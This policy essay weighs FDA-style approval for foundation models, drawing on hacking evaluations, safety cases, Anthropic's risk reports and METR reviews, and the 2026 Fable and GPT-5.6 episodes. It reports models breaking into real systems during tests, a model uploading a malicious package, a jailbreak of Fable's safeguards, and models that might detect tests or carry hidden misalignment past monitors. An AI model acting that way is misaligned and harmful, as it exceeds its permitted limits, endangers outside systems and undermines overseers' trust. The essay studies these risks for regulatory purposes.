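| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what is difficult for a model. The model that defeated AISI's hardest network solved no elite challenges. These results are compatible because the network and the challenges test different skills, but a company could emphasise whichever result suited it. A regulator would have to decide in advance which should count.

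OpenAI already has a threshold of this kind for its own decisions. It rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. While it was still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. AISI thinks its own results support a "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI's wording sensibly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold, since a company that waited for certainty that a model had reached it could release a dangerous model while the evidence was still coming in.

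Testers can test for a specific hazard only after somebody has identified it. In 2026 AI systems attacked real targets when people had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity test. AISI then built a test for this behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. It used other AI models to simulate the scenario, so that no real attack could occur, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Testers can evidently add a test for a new hazard within months, but in this case they did so only after real companies had been attacked.

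Some hazards are harder to test for than hacking. Testers can simulate a computer network quite faithfully and see clearly whether a model breaks in. For biological weapons they have to rely on partial tasks and expert judgement, because nobody can let a model help a volunteer make a weapon to see whether it works. Loss of human control is even harder to test for, because there is little agreement on how to measure it.

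### Safety cases

A developer can use a safety case to argue that a model is safe without testing for every harm separately. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long used them. For an AI model, the argument can be that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or that safeguards would prevent one.

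Developers can sometimes argue that a model is safe without listing its uses, by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. If a model cannot plan and hide a long operation against its developer, it cannot do so in any task or language. A safeguard can also work without such a list. If a developer reviews every change a model makes to important code, the review may catch a harmful change whatever its cause.

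Anthropic has tried this approach in public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models' own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In the company's much longer *Risk Report* of August 2026, the section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) rests on eight main claims. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

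One such claim can make up for some of the doubt about another. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals nobody has noticed, and a 60 percent chance that safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from this source is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent. (These figures are invented, not taken from Anthropic's report.) This works provided that a model with dangerous goals is not also better at getting around safeguards.

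But Anthropic's seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", raises the original problem again. A threat model describes how a harm might come about, so the claim means that the company has thought of enough of the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. If it has missed an important one, the conclusion may be false even if all the other claims are true. A safety case can use much broader categories than a list of tests, which makes it easier to be thorough, but someone still has to think of the ways harm could come about.

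A report like Anthropic's also covers only selected harms. Anthropic's report deals with catastrophes from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, so a hospital could not learn from it how often the model overlooks a heart attack.

### What METR made of Anthropic's argument

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring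 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact parts of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. A public regulator would presumably also want to see the underlying evidence, and would not let the company decide what to publish about it.

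The agreement between METR and Anthropic is somewhat reassuring about the models of July 2026, but less so about later ones. The argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as models become more capable, and in June METR already could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with its own tasks. If a developer can no longer make this argument, it has to rely on safeguards and alignment training, which METR found less convincing.

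Another part of the same report shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold even to a single named hazard, in this case that AI might dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data, so lack of access does not fully explain the uncertainty. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons to revise its thresholds as it learns more, but it also benefits if the new ones are easier to meet, which is an argument for letting somebody else set them.

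### What is left of the argument

The AI Now Institute was right that nobody can list all of a foundation model's harms in advance. That alone doesn't rule out requiring approval, because the same is true of drugs. The number of possible combinations is less of an obstacle than it seems, because tests are cheap and results from one combination often carry over to others. Testers can also measure some of the most serious hazards, such as hacking, without knowing how customers will use the model.

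It is much harder to dispute the narrower claim that tests before release cannot establish that a foundation model is safe for every use. Tests can show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, and a regulator could refuse or restrict the model for that reason. A good result is weaker evidence, because testers may have missed a rare failure, the model may have detected the test and changed its output, or somebody may modify the model afterwards.

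An approval based on such tests would therefore mean less than the approval of a drug. A foundation model has no label stating its use, so the regulator would have no particular benefit to weigh against the risks. It could certify only that one version, with certain safeguards, had stayed below the agreed limits on certain hazards. That would be useful to know about hacking or biological weapons, but the health company would still have to find out for itself how many emergencies its chatbot misses.

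## The case for and against approving foundation models

An approval that covered only a few hazards could still be worthwhile if those hazards were severe. In December 2023, a month before the AI Now Institute's memo, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of the FDA and recommended that foundation models themselves require approval. *Safe before sale* draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares foundation models with class III medical devices, the riskiest kind. The institute judges the models to be at least as complex as those devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous, but concedes that their exact risks are unclear. The two institutes therefore agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether a regulator that knows so little should hold a model back until it knows more.

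The detailed case for licensing frontier models dates from July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly after release. They proposed safety standards, a register of frontier models and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences to release or even develop such models. Because some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, the suspicion that leading developers want licensing for their own benefit arose at about the same time as the proposal.

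### Reasons for a gate at the model

A flaw in a foundation model can reach every product that companies build on it. Suppose 500 companies each build a product on the same model, and each has an 80 percent chance of noticing the flaw in testing. About 100 of them would still sell a product with the flaw, although a single check of the model might have caught it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the main approval check at the foundation model stage because that is "the most obvious point at which risks can proliferate".

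A regulator would also have fewer companies to deal with, because few can afford to train the most capable models. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training one at over $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion by 2027. A small health company that makes a symptom-checking chatbot cannot inspect the underlying model's training data and would not know how to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The model's developer has the access, staff and money to do both.

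Open-weight models add another reason, because nobody can recall them. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being good. Over its life it would bring a benefit of 1 if it is good and do a harm of 8 if it is bad. (These figures are invented.) The regulator can approve it now or spend a quarter of its life on tests that settle the question:

- Testing first is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68.
- If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch off a bad one after a quarter of its life, immediate approval is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 8 × 0.25, or 0.70.
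- If anyone can download the weights, the harm continues and immediate approval is worth only 0.9 − 0.1 × 8, or 0.10.

With these numbers, the regulator should approve the hosted model now and watch it, but make the developer of the open-weight model wait.

Some harms involve no application. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network can ask a general-purpose model for help directly, and a regulator that reviews only products with a stated use would miss that risk.

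The argument for requiring approval of foundation models is strongest for a short list of severe hazards, such as hacking, that testers can measure without knowing who the customers are. It does not support requiring approval for everything a model does. A gap in a model's medical knowledge, for example, may spread to hundreds of products, but reviewers would probably find it only by testing the model for a medical purpose.

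### Three designs

*Certified Safe* offers a more detailed design than the Ada Lovelace Institute's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a third. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in full in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

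| | Ada Lovelace Institute | *Certified Safe* | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Release of a highly capable foundation model; also high-risk uses of it | A plan to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power | Training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it |
| What evidence is due | Documentation of the model and its data, a risk assessment, outside audits | Forecasts of the model's abilities and proof of security, then an experiment for each agreed requirement | The company's risk assessment, plus outside tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks |
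| Who decides | A regulator for the model, existing agencies for its uses | One regulator | The government; agencies or licensed private bodies do the testing |
| Where the gates fall | Before the model goes on sale, and again before some applications do | Before training and before release | The government can block training, internal use or release |

In *Certified Safe*, the regulator and the developer work out the tests while the model is still in training, much as the FDA agrees on end points with drug companies. The regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. If the finished model passes, it receives a "deployment card" that states the conditions under which the developer may release it.

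The design borrows mainly from the FAA. *Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That record makes certification look better than it is, because it leaves out the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing.

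The designs differ most in what happens when the regulator is unsure. In the first two, a model without approval stays off the market. Amodei's outline would let the government block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", which suggests that a company could release a model unless the government acted. The American drug law of 1938 worked in a similar way until Congress required explicit approval in 1962.

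An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, went less far. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the threat also had to be imminent, and that critics accused the company of dictating an acceptable body count.

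Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal because it is very hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Many models of doubtful safety will go on sale if the government must prove danger, while requiring developers to prove safety may keep many harmless models off the market.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants AI to go through an approval process like the FDA's for drugs. Shibu (2026) reported the proposal in October in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton told a podcast that a company can't simply develop a drug and sell it, but must convince the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He said AI developers should face at least such a requirement. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026),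 says that Hinton had heard the idea at a private briefing for US senators, and that he does not think AI development can or should stop.

The proposal does not specify what a developer would have to show. Since no developer could prove that a frontier model is harmless in every use, a strict version of Hinton's rule would amount to a ban. A workable version would need limits for each hazard and a standard of proof.

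### Break-ins before any sale

All three designs have a gate before release, but a model can do damage before it has any customers. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

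Approval at the point of sale comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. It could even increase the danger, since companies would have to run more hacking tests to get approved. The FDA faces the same problem with drug trials, so companies need its permission before testing a drug on humans.

An earlier gate could still miss harm that occurs during testing. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and up to 90 later. The fingerprint would show which version the auditor had on file, but the wait would not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during testing.

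*Certified Safe* puts regulatory review at a better point, before training starts. The regulator would verify the developer's safety and security measures, which could include isolating test networks. But an inspector who approved a sound plan might not know about a configuration error made months later.

More than 400 scientists, including Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have asked for a simpler rule, that models capable of hacking have no internet access by default, according to *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026). *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that their letter also calls for an international regulator and for companies to make breaches public. A rule about internet access, backed by surprise inspections, addresses the cause of these incidents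 more directly than approving or rejecting the model would.

Developers' own use of their models is another reason for early gates. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. A model with hidden faults could therefore affect its successors even if nobody outside the company ever used it. Amodei suggests making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one; Anthropic already waits 14 days.

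Such a wait may not slow progress by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a model that forecasts how AI might speed up its own development. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on one forecasting model, but they suggest that the wait would be useful mainly as time for testing and would do little by itself to give society years to prepare.

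Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would reverse the order of the gates, so that the public could use a model for at least 90 days before it helped to build its successor. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes the argument as saying that a company that does not trust its model with the public should not trust it with the riskier job of building the next one. Millions of users would also find faults that testers miss. But public release and internal use carry different kinds of risk. A model that is very good at hacking might be fairly safe when only a few supervised researchers can use it, but dangerous once anyone can.

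### Staged access and drug trials

Anthropic faced that problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, those organisations could use it to secure their own software. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

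Releasing a model in stages resembles the phases of a drug trial, in which a few dozen people take the drug before thousands do. In both cases an early mistake affects fewer people, and the company can stop. This works well for a hosted model, because the developer controls who has access, but not for open weights, which any early recipient could pass on.

Project Glasswing resembles a drug trial less closely in the evidence it produces. Participants in a phase 3 trial are meant to resemble later patients, but the organisations in Project Glasswing were defenders. Their experience could show how useful the model was for finding and fixing flaws, but not how criminals would use it or whether the safeguards would stop them. Anthropic also decided for itself when to widen access, whereas a drug company needs results that satisfy the FDA.

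In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The regulator might have settled the second point with a trial, for example by asking some security teams to work with the model and others without it, then comparing how many serious flaws each group found.

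The early stage gave defenders a head start of about two months, even without good evidence. Drug trials have no equivalent, because releasing a drug does not help the disease. The head start is also worth money to the chosen organisations, so a regulator that required staged access should set public criteria for who gets access first.

### Delay, and models that age faster than reviews

Amodei's views only partly support the case for FDA-style delay. In his June essay, he complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and worries that slow agencies will hold up the medical advances that AI makes possible. He also defends Anthropic's earlier preference for disclosure over binding rules, arguing that regulators in 2023 and 2024 knew too little about the risks to write useful ones. He argues that Mythos Preview has since made the danger concrete,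 and that AI now needs stricter rules than the fields it speeds up.

The earlier rule for applications, that testing first is worthwhile if (1 − p)H > dpB, also applies here. Suppose a frontier model stays in use for six months and a review takes two, so that d, the share of its life spent on testing, is one third. If p is 0.95, the harm must be more than about six times the benefit to justify testing first, still assuming that the tests are perfect. A review of that length would be hard to justify for ordinary errors but easy for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

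The objection also tends to overstate what customers lose during a two-month review. They can still use the previous model, so they only miss the new model's improvements for those two months. That loss may be large for scientists and small for someone who wants help with a letter.

A regulator can save time too. Under *Certified Safe*, much of the preparation takes place during training. annawang would apply the wait only to a family of models that is substantially more capable than the last one to complete it, so minor updates would not have to wait. The regulator would have to decide what counts as substantial, and developers would have a reason to split one big improvement into several small ones. annawang's proposal to compare each version with the last one the regulator reviewed would make this harder.

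### Who gains from the rules

Large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists this among the main limits of its own proposal. It suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. In a December 2023 interview with Tech Policy Press, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale*, cited an estimate that the EU's rules for the most capable models would add less than 2 percent to costs. Their own proposal, however, goes further than those rules. Dunlop also thought the price of data and computing power might push the industry towards a few large firms anyway.

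That reply works for companies that train frontier models from scratch. On a billion-dollar training run, 2 percent is $20 million, which is unlikely to decide who competes. But if a start-up finds a much cheaper way to train a capable model, a fixed cost of $20 million could exceed its whole training budget. Exempting companies with low revenue may not solve this; Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

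Critics also suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would hurt their rivals. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that they hope to "cement their market position and block new competitors". David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September he had described fears about AI as a political ploy by the major companies, Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, considers it foolish to claim that AI needs no rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

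Sacks also thinks that developers should make sure their technology is safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture, because companies that would invent a panic for profit are poor candidates for policing themselves. Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because a single careless company could put the public at risk. Developers do sometimes hold back, though the next company might not. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI had shelved a model shortly before Hinton's interview, after tests raised doubts about whether it would respect the limits on its permissions.

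The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of these proposals much better than others. A company's motives are hard to know, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would burden. A waiting period before a new model may be used to help with research would most burden the company with the best model, so a leader trying to stay ahead would be unlikely to choose it. The same is true of giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, another of Amodei's principles. Compulsory testing, however, has a large fixed cost, which favours big companies. The high threshold for harm in Anthropic's leaked draft would have protected the makers of the most dangerous models, including Anthropic.

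Capture can also happen after a law has passed. The agency may depend on companies for expertise, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees to help fund a well-resourced regulator, and offers as a comparison the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff. Critics can object that an agency will go easy on the companies that fund it. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and in exchange promises to meet review deadlines, so the fees do come with pressure to work faster.

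Fees are less of a problem if the law sets the amount and companies owe it whatever the agency decides. Having the regulator assign auditors would remove the reason they have to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. The Ada Lovelace Institute would also give the public a formal say, as patient representatives have at the FDA.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American approval requirement would apply to foreign companies that sell to American customers, just as the FDA's rules apply to imported drugs. Stein pointed out that countries can also accept each other's approvals if their standards match, and said that India raised its standards for medicines partly to gain that acceptance. The prospect of selling abroad would give foreign developers a commercial reason to comply.

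Requiring approval for foundation models would not stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight model from abroad. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require websites that host models to remove dangerous ones, but copies would remain elsewhere. If the best downloadable models are six months behind the approved ones, an approval requirement delays the criminal by about six months at most. That could still be enough time for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, if they get access to the model first.

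Strict rules might let Chinese developers catch up, so Amodei would combine them with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is not enough, because making superintelligent AI safe would mean slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

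A US approval requirement can prevent an American company from releasing a model with poor safeguards, whatever China does. The objection that it cannot by itself stop every country from building dangerous AI is fair only against people who promise that it will.

### Free speech and the powers of an agency

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints, which are government actions that stop speech before it happens. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court struck down rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but developers could still argue that an approval rule for models is a prior restraint.

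The free-speech argument against approval is strongest for open weights, because the developer publishes them. Even there, it is weaker than for source code, which programmers read to learn from each other, because nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights that way. Courts have also allowed more regulation of what software does than of what it expresses. A company that rents out a model over the internet looks more like a service provider than a publisher, and one that trains a model in private has no audience. An approval requirement early in development may therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication.

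If courts treated a release as speech, putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Hinton wants, would be a serious problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a judge must be able to review the decision quickly. Amodei's version, in which the government has to find an unacceptable risk and follow a defined procedure, would fit that ruling better.

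An agency would also have less freedom to interpret its own powers than the FDA had for most of its history. The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference, the 40-year-old doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what such a law means.

If Congress required approval for "frontier models" without defining the term, the agency might at first cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and then lower the threshold when a model trained with fewer calculations turned out to be just as dangerous. That model's developer could sue, and a judge who knew little about AI might decide that the agency had misread the law. Congress could avoid that dispute by writing the number into the law, but it would then have to amend the law whenever training methods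 changed.

Under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency the discretion to define a term. Courts also still give some weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a test revealed a dangerous ability. Congress would also have to authorise the veto explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation for agency decisions of great economic importance, and blocking a leading AI model would probably qualify.

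Such a law may not come soon. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

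## How governments examine foundation models before release

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a foundation model. Yet in June 2026 the US government forced one off the market three days after its launch, then persuaded another developer to hold back its newest model for almost two weeks. Three questions about how governments examine models follow from the definition of approval regulation: whether the developer has to test the model, who sees the results, and whether anyone outside the company can refuse to allow its release.

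### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It deals with "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify, without considering other dangers such as help with biological weapons.

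The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three elements:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered.
2. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, so that organisations such as hospitals and banks can strengthen their defences early.

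The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

A developer may decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for a model that does badly in the tests. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expected that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk scrutiny on national security grounds.

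### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

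On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

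Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it, and the government did not publish a competing account.

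The Commerce Department probably based the Anthropic directive on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, but never one this broad.

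Export law was a poor fit for the problem. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, while Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access to the models. The order also had no effect on Kimi. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

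Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the model had to be off the market for 19 days.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

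- how much it adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

If Anthropic's test results are correct, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. A scale like this could provide an agreed standard for recalls, as an end point does for drug trials, although a regulator would want to set the cutoff itself.

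### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for this, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

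OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but according to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval. If he did, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because Lutnick had demonstrated the Commerce Department's power two weeks earlier.

CAISI ran further tests and officials met the company. The administration approved the release in early July, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public launch followed on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman mentioned "many changes" made after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". Neither the company nor the government seems to have explained which changes were necessary for the release. The government had not publicly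 confirmed its approval when Politis reported on the launch in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

### An approval regime without published standards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that the White House may have in effect created an FDA for AI while officially denying it. It calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than the FDA, which has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A formal regime would also publish its reasons and let companies appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

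The charge fits GPT-5.6 well. Government experts tested the model, and the company waited for officials to decide. No law required this, but the threat of export controls may have had the same effect. Fable is a weaker example because Anthropic launched it without needing permission. The government stepped in afterwards, which is closer to a recall than to a refusal of approval.

Cato also blames the executive order for the process, but the framework did not exist yet in June, and the export powers came from a 2018 law. The Fable case also does not support Cato's claim that companies are likely to face retaliation if they refuse testing, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch and this did not protect it.

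Cato is right that standards are missing, and their absence does more than inconvenience two companies. A developer that doesn't know what would satisfy the government can't plan its tests to meet those expectations, and may put its effort into good relations with officials instead. Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out bad motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Published reasons would have helped settle whether that suspicion was correct.

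In the officials' defence, they had no law designed for this new kind of model. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department may have no alternative to such one-off letters unless the government considers broader safety rules. A regulator also needs the power to act within days when someone discovers a dangerous flaw. Congress could let an agency suspend a model at once, provided that the agency published its reasons soon afterwards and a court could review them.

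Cato considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but it still wants Congress to write a law with clear limits and oversight. Anthropic has also asked for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by 3 August, about when the 60 days ran out. An official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported.

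There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, since developers could train their models on published questions and detailed hacking tests might help hackers. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models exceed it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside has the access and the expertise to notice. The federation proposes two changes:

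- Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for "trusted partners". At present there are none, so a hospital or a bank cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access.

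These changes would make errors in the benchmark easier to catch without revealing its contents, though each assessment would take somewhat longer. The framework would still be voluntary, and a company in Anthropic's position would still have nowhere to appeal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with the industry. The order merely replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, carries the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

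1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

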